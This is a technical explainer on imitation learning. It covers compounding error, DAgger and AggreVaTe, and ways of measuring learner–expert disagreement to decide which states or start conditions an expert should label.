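# Choosing training data for imitation learning by where the learner and its expert disagree

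## Why does an imitation learner need labels for its own mistakes?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model, the *learner*, learns a task by copying an *expert* that can already do it. The expert may be a person at the controls, a planning program, or another model with more computing power or better information. Engineers use imitation learning for robots, self-driving vehicles and language models, mostly where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a scoring rule that rewards it.

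A learner usually gets into far more situations than an expert can label, so someone has to choose which ones the expert sees. One method favours situations where the learner and the expert would act differently, or from which they would end up with different results. The argument for this method starts from an older finding that a learner trained only on good behaviour can go badly wrong after its first mistake.

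### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

A robot arm that has to fetch one object from a crowded table must first push the neighbouring objects away to make room for its gripper. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, with eleven objects in a workspace about 45 cm square and 16 pushing motions to choose from. The *state* is where the arm is and how each object lies at one moment. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, here one of the 16 pushes. A *rollout* is one attempt at the task, from the opening arrangement to its end. The expert is a policy that the researchers trained in simulation with the exact position of every object. The learner has less information, because the arm often blocks the camera's view of the table.

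The simplest way to train the learner is *behaviour cloning*. The expert performs the task many times, researchers record each state and the expert's action in it, and the learner fits those pairs by supervised learning. When the learner chooses from a fixed set of actions, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the usual loss for one pair as −ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's policy assigns to the expert's action a in state s. Training reduces the average loss over the pairs.

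Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will be used on cases from the same distribution as its training data. This is often reasonable for a photo classifier, since its answer to one photo doesn't affect which photo comes next. A push, however, changes the arrangement of objects that the learner must deal with next. Suppose the learner shoves a neighbouring object two centimetres too far. The expert would not have produced that arrangement, so the training data may hold nothing like it, and the learner's next push is closer to a guess. A bad guess then produces an even more unfamiliar arrangement. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner visits is called *covariate shift*, and the resulting build-up of mistakes is called *compounding error*. The first mistake can have many causes, and Santana lists a network too small to reproduce the expert,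 too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, and surroundings that respond differently to the same action.

Pomerleau described the problem around 1990 in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The ALVINN neural network learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van by watching a human driver, but a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. Pomerleau therefore used software to shift and rotate each camera image into 14 extra views, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres off its line, and a simple steering model to adjust the driver's steering for each view. This works because the right steering for a position nobody drove into can be calculated from geometry. No similar calculation gives the right action for a jumbled table, so the expert has to supply it.

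### How fast the errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad compounding can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a rollout under the learner's policy π, and J(π*) for the expert's. If the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states that *the expert* visits, then

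J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

Intuitively, the learner has T chances to make its first error, each with probability about ε, so the chance that it ever leaves the expert's path is at most about Tε. Once it has left, it has no training data to guide it, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step. There may be nearly T of these steps, so multiplying Tε by T gives the bound.

With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows up to 10 units of extra cost out of a possible 100. A classifier with the same error rate would make an average of 0.1 errors on 100 unrelated questions.

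Real tasks can come close to this worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example from Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. An error carries forward until another error cancels it. For the same 100 steps and the same error rate, the example's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, 47 times what the error rate alone would suggest.

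Ross and colleagues also proved a gentler bound, with different conditions. Let ε now be the learner's error rate in the states that *the learner* visits. Suppose too that one wrong action, with the expert in charge from then on, never adds more than u to the total cost. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof uses hybrid rollouts in which the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert acts for the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes the cost only if the two would act differently at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up these changes over all T steps gives a bound of uTε.

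If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. On the cluttered table, a push that wedges two objects together might take a few more pushes to fix, but a push that sends an object out of the workspace makes the attempt fail.

The two formulas also use ε for different error rates. In the first, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, while in the gentler bound it is the error rate on the learner's own, messier states. A low error rate may be harder to achieve on the learner's states, and the gentler bound provides no method for achieving it.

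### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, as a way to get there. It runs in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first learner trains on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. The current learner attempts the task. At each step a weighted coin decides who acts: the expert with probability β, the learner with probability 1 − β.
3. The expert labels every state in the rollout with the action it would take there, whoever actually acted.
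4. The new pairs join the pairs from all earlier rounds.
5. A new learner trains on the whole collection, and the procedure goes back to step 2.
6. After the last round, a validation test picks the best learner of the series.

Santana explains that the mixing parameter β switches between the expert's action and the learner's rather than averaging them. It usually starts at 1, which makes the first round pure demonstration, and its average over the rounds must shrink towards zero. It is meant to keep early, clumsy learners out of situations that a better learner would never meet. The simplest schedule drops β to 0 after the first round. In the game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert, Ross and colleagues found that halving β each round got the learner slightly further than the simplest schedule did (3,030 units of distance per stage against 2,980). They suspected that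 early learners without help spent too long stuck at one spot, which filled the data with near-copies of a single scene. Shrinking β by only a tenth each round slowed learning.

The argument that a learner trained on its predecessors' mistakes should do well on its own comes from online learning, the study of predictors that face a fresh batch of cases each round. If the loss function is bounded and strongly convex, a learner that retrains each round on all the data so far has an average loss that approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. In DAgger, each round's batch consists of states from the current learner's rollouts, so if the average loss over the rounds is low, at least one learner in the series must do well on the states it visits itself. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, that learner's extra cost is at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the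 loss of the best single policy on all the collected states.

The experiments agreed with the theory. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, additional laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned learner because the laps were so similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, at one lap per round, the learner never fell off the track. In the Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned learner had no example of what to do when it was right up against one and got stuck there.

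DAgger does little for a learner that cannot do the task at all. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) includes two animal-tracking tasks on which behaviour cloning scored 0%. The researchers collected 50 DAgger rollouts per task, with the expert acting a tenth of the time, and both scores stayed at 0%. They attributed the failures to the complexity of the annotation work rather than to compounding error.

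### When the gap closes and when it widens

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the performance gap between behaviour cloning and its expert can grow linearly in T too, rather than quadratically. The result requires the logarithmic loss described above, an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, a learner able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and one set of parameters for all time steps. Under those conditions, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot do better in general when supervision is measured in whole rollouts.

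Those conditions are demanding, and without them it can be much harder to learn from expert data alone. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied actions that vary smoothly, such as a robot's motor commands. They constructed problems in which a simple, smooth learner with only expert data makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. More elaborate policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered an expert that sometimes acts at random. To match how the expert behaves without the random actions, a learner may need a number of recorded rollouts exponential in T if it has no other data, but only a polynomial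 number if it can query the expert on the states it reaches itself.

Querying the expert can also help a learner that cannot reproduce the expert's policy at all. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved that a learner which queries the expert along its own rollouts can succeed with just a model of how much reward each action eventually leads to under the expert. That can be much simpler than a model of the expert's exact choices. With only recorded demonstrations, the simpler model is not enough in general.

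The cluttered table is such a case. The expert acts on the position of every object, while the learner acts only on what the camera picks up, so two arrangements that need different pushes may give the learner identical input. Foster and colleagues' reassuring result does not apply here, so the size of the gap has to be measured by experiment.

### The same number of labels from different states

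Every round of DAgger adds labels, so if DAgger beats behaviour cloning in a direct comparison, the reason may be the kind of states in its data or just the larger amount of data. In the object-retrieval study, the first DAgger round raised success from 66.7% to 87.1%, but it also more than doubled the number of labels.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues dealt with this by matching the number of labels. They trained one learner on 26,373 expert labels from states the expert had visited, and another on the same number of expert labels from states the learner had visited. They then gave behaviour cloning as many labels as DAgger had gathered after three rounds. Every learner received 10,000 training updates. Each figure below is an average over three training runs, evaluated on 511 simulated scenes not used in training.

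| Number of labels | Success with labels on expert states | Success with labels on learner states |
|---|---|---|
| 26,373 | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| 111,555 | 78.8% | 90.7% (three DAgger rounds, including the original expert states) |

In the top row, the same expert supplies the same number of labels, and only the source of the states differs. Labeling the learner's states instead of the expert's gains 21.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.3 to 23.9). In the middle column, the states all come from the expert and the number of labels roughly quadruples, which gains 12.1 points. Extra demonstrations helped here, unlike in the kart game, but the small set of learner-state labels still beat the large set of expert-state labels by 9 points. The gap in the bottom row is 11.9 points, but that comparison is slightly less clean because the DAgger data mix states from both sources.

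The failures changed too. The learner cloned from 26,373 labels ran out of its allowance of moves in 18.0% of scenes and pushed something out of the workspace in 15.3%. For the final DAgger learner those figures were 2.1% and 7.2%. Dithering almost disappeared, while the irreversible error only halved, which is roughly what one would expect if labels on the learner's own states mainly teach recovery. (This last comparison does not hold the number of labels fixed.)

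This result comes from one simulated task with flat clutter and objects of known shape. The training loss also gave up to three times the weight to decisions that left little room for recovery, but it did so for both cloning and DAgger, so the weighting is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Which states should the expert label?

DAgger asks the expert about every state the learner visits and treats all the answers alike. More selective methods have to improve on this baseline. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it effective but "query-inefficient", and the retrieval study supports that description. Its second and third DAgger rounds together used about 54,000 labels and raised success by 3.6 points, and the confidence interval for each round's gain includes zero. The expert in that study was a program that could label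 states with little effort, but a human expert could hardly supply that many labels.

An obvious way to reduce labelling is to label a random sample of the states the learner visits. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) analysed a version of DAgger that sends the expert one state per round, drawn uniformly from those the current learner visits. They measured labelling effort per state instead of per rollout. By that measure, the method has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from and an interactive label does not take too much more effort than a recorded one. On several simulated locomotion tasks, it matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels.

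Choosing states at random already works well once the pool consists of the learner's own states. But it uses some queries on states where the learner would have acted correctly anyway, and others on near-copies of scenes the expert has already labelled. A more selective rule could avoid some of these queries, though DAgger's guarantee concerns an average in which each state counts as often as the learner meets it, and favouring some states changes that average. This leaves the question of which of the learner's states to ask about when the expert will answer only a few hundred queries.

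## What counts as disagreement between a learner and its expert?

Choosing states by disagreement requires a way to measure it. The simplest measure compares the learner's action with the expert's in the same state. Researchers have also weighted that comparison by how much harm the learner's action does, or compared how complete rollouts end instead of comparing individual actions. These measures can rank the same states in opposite orders, so it matters which one a study used.

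### Action disagreement

If the learner picks from a fixed list of actions, like the 16 pushes on the cluttered table, *action disagreement* in state s is

d(s) = 1 if π(s) ≠ π*(s), and 0 if they match,

where π is the learner's policy and π* the expert's. The average of d(s) over the states the learner visits is the error rate ε in Ross and colleagues' bound of uTε. For actions on a continuous scale, a common choice is the squared distance:

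d(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖².

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used this formula for a car in a racing simulator and counted the learner as deviating when the distance exceeded a threshold τ. They compared only the steering angles, although the car also had a brake. When an action has several parts, someone has to decide how much each part counts. The robot arm in Samuel and Verma (2026), *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators*, has motors that take a torque and bellows that take an air pressure. Torque and pressure have no common unit, and Samuel and Verma rescaled both to run from −1 to 1.

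For policies that choose at random among several actions, *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compares the two policies' probabilities by adding up |π(a | s) − π*(a | s)| over all actions a. The total is 0 if the policies are identical in state s and 2 if they have no action in common.

All these formulas treat the expert's action as the only right answer. Xue and colleagues give the example of a car behind a slow vehicle, where the expert would stay back and the learner would overtake. Their steering would differ a lot, though both choices may be fine. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives as one reason scores on recorded drives often fail to match results from a simulator that responds to the car. A yes-or-no measure has a related problem, because it counts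 a mismatch as a full 1 even when the two actions are about equally good. *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC* (2026) trains a neural network to control a power converter. Its mismatches seemed to cluster near the boundaries between switching modes, where the two modes are probably about equally good.

A small average difference from the expert doesn't guarantee good performance either. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared seven newer driving systems on how far their planned paths strayed from a reference path and how well they drove in simulation. The system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. The rank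 correlation between error and driving score was −0.36, in the expected direction, but seven systems are too few to distinguish it from zero.

It also matters whether disagreement is measured on the expert's states or the learner's. Samuel and Verma's behaviour-cloned learner for a two-segment arm had an action error of only 0.09 on states from the expert's rollouts, yet it succeeded in 55.4% of attempts and collided in 16%. For a later learner on a three-segment arm, they measured the distance between the learner's action and the expert's along the learner's own rollouts. This distance averaged 0.60 in failed attempts and 0.32 in successful ones. Action disagreement on the learner's own states therefore carried some information about failure, though it couldn't separate harmful differences from harmless ones.

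### Cost-weighted disagreement

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, objected that DAgger treats every departure from the expert alike. In their example, a learner driving near a cliff goes straight over the edge. From then on the expert's answer is to keep going straight, which is very easy to copy. A learner could therefore agree with the expert almost all the time and still have a terrible policy.

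They proposed judging an action by the expert's *cost-to-go*. Write Q*ₜ(s, a) for the expected total cost from step t to the end of the task if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert does everything afterwards. *Cost-weighted disagreement* is then

A*ₜ(s) = Q*ₜ(s, π(s)) − Q*ₜ(s, π*(s)).

It is how much worse the task is likely to end if the learner makes this one decision and the expert makes the rest. The u in Ross and colleagues' bound is an upper limit on this difference.

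Suppose a car is heading for a cliff edge at 20 metres per second. Full braking takes 8 metres per second off its speed every second, so it can stop in 25 metres. The brake setting runs from 0 to 1, each time step lasts a tenth of a second, and the penalty is 1 if the car goes over the edge and 0 if it doesn't.

| Distance to the edge | Expert's brake | Learner's brake | Squared difference | Cost-weighted disagreement |
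|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 25.2 m | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1 |

At 100 metres from the edge, the learner brakes hard for no reason. The car loses a little speed before the expert takes over, and no harm is done. At 25.2 metres, full braking would stop the car 20 cm short of the edge. The learner brakes at 80% for a single step, and even with full braking from then on, the car needs 25.4 metres to stop, so it goes over. Action disagreement is 25 times larger in the harmless case, and any threshold between 0.04 and 1 would flag only that case. Zhang and Cho's steering-only distance would be 0 in both.

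Ross and Bagnell built the AggreVaTe algorithm on this idea. It estimates cost-to-go by trying actions out. In each rollout, the current learner acts until a random step, the agent tries some action there, and the expert finishes the task. The cost from that step onwards is one estimate of Q*. The next learner trains on all the estimates so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

This takes many rollouts, because each one yields only one number for one action in one state, while DAgger gets a label at every step. Estimating A* directly requires finishing at least two rollouts from the same state, one after the learner's action and one after the expert's. That is easy in a simulator that can save and reload a state, but hard with a real car. Ross and Bagnell suggest training by plain imitation until the policy is reasonable and only then refining it with cost-to-go.

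Unlike a distance, cost-weighted disagreement can be negative, which means the learner's action was better than the expert's. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) extended AggreVaTe to deep networks and trained some learners that outperformed an imperfect expert. Distance and cost-weighted disagreement are the same when the task's cost is the distance from the expert's action, which is why *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) treats DAgger as a special case of AggreVaTe.

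The weakness of cost-to-go is that it assumes the expert takes over after one step, when the finished learner will have no such help. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on either side and a longer, safe one. Only the expert can drive the narrow road safely. Turning onto it still has a low cost-to-go, because the expert would drive the rest of the way, so AggreVaTe may train a learner that takes the narrow road and eventually falls off.

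### Outcome disagreement

*Outcome disagreement* does without the imagined rescue. The learner and the expert each attempt the whole task from the same start condition x. Let Y_L(x) be 1 if the learner succeeds and 0 if it fails, and define Y_E(x) in the same way for the expert. Then

D(x) = Y_E(x) − Y_L(x).

Disagreement can be defined by outcomes instead of actions, so that a learner that takes a different route to the same outcome still agrees with its expert. Outcomes can be more detailed than success or failure. *Specification-Guided Data Aggregation for Semantically Aware Imitation Learning* (2023) groups the possible environments by which of the meaningfully different outcomes the agent reaches.

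The learner and expert have to be compared from the same start conditions. On identical goals, Samuel and Verma's expert succeeded 95.0% of the time and their two-segment learner 92.4%. The learner looked better when the goals differed, because it succeeded on 93.7% of its test goals while the expert succeeded on 91.4% of the goals in its demonstrations.

A disagreement in outcome covers a whole rollout and doesn't show which step went wrong. If the same car starts 27 metres from the edge, the expert brakes fully and stops with 2 metres to spare, while the learner brakes at 80% throughout and goes over the edge on the twentieth step. Action disagreement is 0.04 at each of those steps, so it doesn't single any of them out.

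One way to find the decisive step is to let the expert take over at different points. After five steps of weak braking, full braking still stops the car 16 cm short of the edge, but after six it is too late. Cost-weighted disagreement is therefore 1 at the sixth step and 0 at the other nineteen. However, the car went over because there were six weak steps in a row; a single one would have used up at most 40 cm of the 2-metre margin. So labels for the first five steps are worth having too, although their cost-weighted disagreement is zero.

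The twenty values add up to 1, which is also the outcome disagreement for this start condition. This follows from a general identity that Ross and Bagnell use, the *performance difference lemma*:

J(π) − J(π*) = E[A*₁(s₁)] + E[A*₂(s₂)] + … + E[A*_T(s_T)],

where sₜ is the state the learner reaches at step t, and E is an average over its rollouts. The proof uses the same hybrid rollouts as the proof of the uTε bound. If failure costs 1 and success costs 0, the left-hand side is the learner's failure rate minus the expert's. On average, then, outcome disagreement is the sum of the cost-weighted disagreements along the learner's rollout.

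Trying every takeover point uses a lot of expert time. In *DISEIL*, Khanal, A V and Rana (2026) instead mark a failure without consulting the expert, at the first step where the policy's own loss rises above a threshold and stays there for several steps. They argue that a demonstration from a later point may teach the learner to recover from a mistake that has already built up, when it would be better to avoid it. The marked step is a guess at where the trouble began, because nobody has tested whether a different action there would have prevented the failure.

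### Four possible results

A pair of rollouts from one start condition can end in four ways.

| Result of the pair | D(x) | What the expert's labels can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0 | Usually little, except a faster or safer way to do it |
| Only the expert succeeds | 1 | A way to succeed where the learner now fails |
| Only the learner succeeds | −1 | Possibly a worse method than the learner's own |
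| Both fail | 0 | At best, part of a solution |

Choosing by outcome is useful because it finds start conditions from which the expert succeeds and the learner fails. A new demonstration from such a start shows a way to succeed, and the expert can also label the states in the learner's failed rollout with the actions it would take. Those labels are most useful for states before failure becomes unavoidable, because after that the expert has no good action to show.

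When the learner and expert both succeed, a label may still help if the expert does the task better. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, trained a learner to swing a pendulum upright, and it typically took 1.62 seconds, compared with the expert's 1.35. But extra labels can do harm if the data contain two good but different routes, because a learner that minimises squared error tends to average them and follow neither. For example, averaging a left turn and a right turn around an obstacle would send a car straight into it.

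Labels are riskier still where only the learner succeeds, because the expert's method has just failed from that start. These cases aren't always rare. In the pendulum study, only the learner succeeded from 4.2% of 1,000 start states, and only the expert succeeded from 4.3%. Their overall success rates were therefore almost equal, even though their outcomes differed for 8.5% of the starts. A rule based only on whether the outcomes differ would treat both groups as equally good places to ask the expert for help, so the rule must also use the sign of D(x).

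When the learner and the expert both fail, the remedy may be a better expert. Samuel and Verma's planning program initially reached about 90% of its goals with the three-segment arm. They traced most of the failures they examined to an oscillation that set in when the bellows needed high pressure. More labels from the same program would not have fixed this. After they changed the postures the program aimed for, it reached 299 of 300 new goals. D(x) is 0 both for a shared failure and for a task the learner has already mastered, so outcome disagreement alone can't distinguish them.

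### When the outcomes differ by luck

So far, each rollout has had one fixed result. In many tasks, wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers can change the result even if the policy stays the same. The relevant measure of disagreement is then p_E(x) − p_L(x), where p_E(x) is the expert's chance of success from start condition x and p_L(x) is the learner's. One rollout each from the expert and the learner gives a poor estimate of this difference.

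Suppose the learner and the expert each succeed 80% of the time from some start condition, so there is no real disagreement. If each makes one independent attempt, the chance that the expert succeeds and the learner fails is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Among 1,000 start conditions like this one, about 160 would look like cases where only the expert can do the task.

Each policy now makes ten attempts, and we count a disagreement only if the expert succeeds at least five times more often than the learner. The table gives the chance of counting a disagreement.

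| True chances of success | One pair of rollouts | Ten rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 80%, learner 80% | 16% | 0.6% |
| Expert 90%, learner 30% | 63% | 81% |

The number of false alarms falls from about 160 in 1,000 to about 6, and the rule also catches more of the real gaps. In general, the standard error of the estimated difference after n rollouts each is

√{[p_E(1 − p_E) + p_L(1 − p_L)] / n}.

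For the 80% case this is 0.57 with one pair and 0.18 with ten. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

Half of those rollouts come from the expert. That is practical if the expert is a program, but a person who has made ten attempts from one start condition has already given ten demonstrations there. In a simulator, researchers can give both policies the same random events, such as gusts of wind. This often makes the comparison depend less on luck, although the result may still hold only for those gusts.

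### Disagreement without an expert

Several other quantities are also called disagreement, but they can be computed without consulting the expert. An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task, and its disagreement is the spread of their predictions. *Disagreement Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) trained an ensemble on the expert's demonstrations, then penalised the learner for actions on which the ensemble's predictions varied. In *WISER-RL* (2026), "action-sample disagreement" is the spread among several actions drawn from a single policy.

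These quantities indicate how unsure the learner is, so a gate can use them as an easily computed substitute for disagreement with the expert when deciding whether to call the expert. But the learner can be confident and still be wrong. If five networks trained on the same demonstrations all brake at 80% near a cliff, and that is too little to stop the car, their disagreement is zero even though the car goes over. The networks can also differ widely in a state where any of their actions would be acceptable.

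The theory of *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which examples someone should label, has its own *region of disagreement*. *Activized Learning* (2011) defines it for a set H of candidate classifiers as

DIS(H) = {x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁ and h₂ in H},

and traces the standard algorithm to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner in 1994. The algorithm keeps every candidate that could still be correct given the labels so far, and asks only about examples on which some of these candidates differ. If they all agree on an example, their shared answer must be right, so a label would add nothing. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) still builds on this idea. It uses a *disagreement coefficient*, which compares the size of the region with how far apart the candidates are. A small coefficient means that well-chosen labels can rule out wrong candidates quickly.

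The argument for skipping the remaining examples depends on the correct classifier being among the candidates. An imitation learner often can't meet that condition. On the cluttered table, for example, the learner's partly blocked view may leave it with no policy that matches the expert everywhere. All the candidates could then agree on a push that the expert wouldn't make.

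## How is disagreement turned into a rule for choosing data?

A disagreement measure scores each state or start condition, and a selection rule is needed to turn those scores into a list of labeling requests for the expert. The rule has to produce a new list after each round of training, because the learner's mistakes change as it improves.

### The selection loop

The loop below chooses start conditions by outcome disagreement. Each query asks the expert for one demonstration.

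```
inputs: an expert, initial demonstrations D, a pool X of start conditions,
        a budget, a batch size, a uniform share (for example 20%)

train the learner on D
while some of the budget is left:
    RUN        run the learner from every x in X
    SCORE      score(x) = 1 if the learner fails from x and the expert succeeds
               score(x) = 0 otherwise
    SAMPLE     for each query in the batch:
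                   with probability equal to the uniform share,
                       draw x uniformly from X
                   otherwise draw x with probability proportional to score(x)
                   (if every score is 0, draw x uniformly from X)
    QUERY      ask the expert for a demonstration from each drawn x
    AGGREGATE  add the new demonstrations to D
    RETRAIN    train the learner on D
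    RESCORE    go back to RUN with the new learner
return the learner that does best on start conditions outside X
```

The same loop works for single states. The pool is then the set of states in the learner's latest rollouts, and the expert gives one action per query. Hanczor (2018), in *Improving Imitation Learning through Efficient Expert Querying*, rewrote DAgger in this form. The learner collects unlabelled states, a rule picks a fixed number of them, and the expert labels only those.

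Rescoring matters because a few demonstrations may fix most of a common failure, and the old scores would keep sending queries there. Running the learner again from every start condition takes simulator time but none of the expert's. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015), which describes a method for choosing which of an agent's past experiences to train on, takes less computation because it updates an experience's score only when that experience is used for training. However, an experience with a low first score may wait a very long time to be rescored.

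The number of labels collected between retrainings can matter more than the scores used to choose them. Hanczor retrained the learner after every label on several simulated tasks. When a robot arm had to reach a target point, the learner passed 90% success after about 200 labels, while ordinary DAgger needed 650. In a moon-landing game, it matched the expert after 200 labels instead of 2,800. Both of the faster results came from picking states uniformly from the learner's latest rollout, and on the reaching task, picking the states where the learner was most uncertain did no better. So if a selective method retrains often and the DAgger it is compared with does not, readers may credit the scores with gains that came from frequent retraining. Khanal and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting one demonstration per round for every method and retraining from scratch after each round.

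### Filtering, sampling and weighting

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots and other physical systems, treats when to query the expert and how to weight samples as separate choices. Disagreement can affect either choice, and what it saves depends on where in the training loop it is used.

A *filter* keeps a label only if the learner and the expert disagree. In the power-converter study, an expert program labelled every state the learner visited, and 50,000 mismatches went into the training data. Filtering saves storage and training time, but it doesn't reduce the number of expert queries, because comparing the two actions requires knowing the expert's.

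A filter also discards examples of what the learner should keep doing. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) raises this concern about robots whose human supervisor takes over when something goes wrong. An earlier method, HG-DAgger, trained only on the supervisor's corrections and discarded the robot's own actions. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that the policy can then change so much from one round to the next that it starts failing in new places.

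*Sampling* keeps every case in play but draws the high-scoring ones more often. If zᵢ is the score of case i, Schaul and colleagues draw it with probability

P(i) = zᵢ^α / (z₁^α + z₂^α + … + z_N^α),

where N is the number of cases in the pool. With α = 0 this is uniform sampling from the pool, and a larger α favours high scores more strongly. They add a small constant to each score so that no case has zero probability.

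The two braking errors in the cliff example have squared differences of 1.00 and 0.04. The rule draws the first 25 times as often as the second at α = 1, and five times as often at α = 0.5. Because the first error was the harmless one, a larger α does more damage here, though it would help if the score were a good one. Schaul and colleagues also tried replacing each score with 1 divided by its rank. The ratio between these two errors would then be only 2 at α = 1, and a single extreme score could not dominate the draw.

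Schaul and colleagues warn that the simpler rule of always taking the highest-scoring cases is sensitive to noise and keeps returning to a small, similar set, which the learner may then overfit. Outcome disagreement is especially sensitive to noise when each score comes from a single pair of rollouts.

*Loss weighting* trains on every labelled case but multiplies the loss on case i by a weight wᵢ. On average, this is the same as drawing labelled cases with probability proportional to wᵢ and using the ordinary loss:

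Σ P(i) ℓᵢ = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ, if P(i) = wᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on case i. Mandlekar and colleagues used this equivalence to give corrections more influence without discarding the rest. In each training step, half of the examples came from the supervisor's corrections and half from the robot's own actions. If corrections make up a tenth of the data, each one then counts nine times as much as any other example.

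Drawing cases more often and giving them larger weights are equivalent only on average. Neural networks learn from small random batches, and An, Ying and Zhu (2020) found in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that drawing cases more often works better under those conditions. This is probably because a rare case with a weight of 50 seldom comes up, and when it does, it pushes the learner 50 times as far as an ordinary case. Drawing the case 50 times as often spreads that push over many ordinary steps, which disrupts training less.

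Filtering is weighting with some weights set to zero. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) do both in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, although their weights measure progress instead of disagreement. They estimate how many steps remain until success from each recorded state. Short sequences of actions get more weight the more they reduce that number, and sequences that increase it get a weight of zero. After each round of new rollouts, a search through the recorded states updates all the weights, with no further labels from a person.

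| Use of the scores | What happens | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Filter after labelling | The learner trains only on cases of disagreement | Storage and training time |
| Sampling before the query | High-scoring cases go to the expert more often | Expert labels, if the scores didn't need them |
| Sampling after labelling | High-scoring cases come up more often in training | Training updates |
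| Loss weighting | Errors on high-scoring cases count for more | No labels or data; it changes which errors the learner avoids first |

Sampling after labelling can use information that becomes available only during the query. In *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), a robot that is unsure shows its planned action to a teacher, who approves or rejects it. Later training favours demonstrations from situations where the teacher rejected the plan. A recent rejection gets the highest priority if the robot was confident, and a recent approval gets the lowest. As a demonstration ages, its priority moves towards the middle, because the learner has changed since the demonstration was collected.

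Luijkx and colleagues compared this with uniform sampling from the stored demonstrations as the robot's task changed from packing one set of shapes to packing another, and then to scanning household objects. The two versions did about equally well on the first task. Prioritising helped most clearly after the switch to household objects, which was the bigger change. By then there were also more old demonstrations, so uniform sampling seldom drew the new ones. The method still had to collect all the demonstrations it chose from, although the better learner later needed fewer corrections.

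### When a score costs no labels

A rule for choosing data reduces the number of expert labels needed only if scoring a state takes less work than labeling it. Measuring the true disagreement between the learner's and the expert's actions in a state requires the expert's label for that state, so a rule that chooses single states has to use a prediction of the disagreement.

Outcome disagreement, where the learner fails from a start the expert could succeed from, can be used to choose data. Measuring it requires only a yes or no on whether the expert would succeed, while a demonstration contains an action for every step. Mandlekar and colleagues give the example of a 30-second robot task with 20 actions a second, which has 600 states to label. If a program can work out whether the task is possible from a given start, it can score thousands of start conditions before a person demonstrates anything.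 Where the learner succeeds, the score is zero whatever the expert would do, so the program can skip the check.

Before sending a request to the expert, Khanal and colleagues' system tests whether the robot can reach the proposed start condition, whether a valid path to the goal exists, and whether the learner still fails from there. On their grid task, an ordinary path-search program checks for the path. If a proposal fails any test, the system records the reason and tries another. After several failed proposals, it falls back on a recorded mistake that it has not yet used. None of this takes expert time, which matters on the grid task because the expert there is a person.

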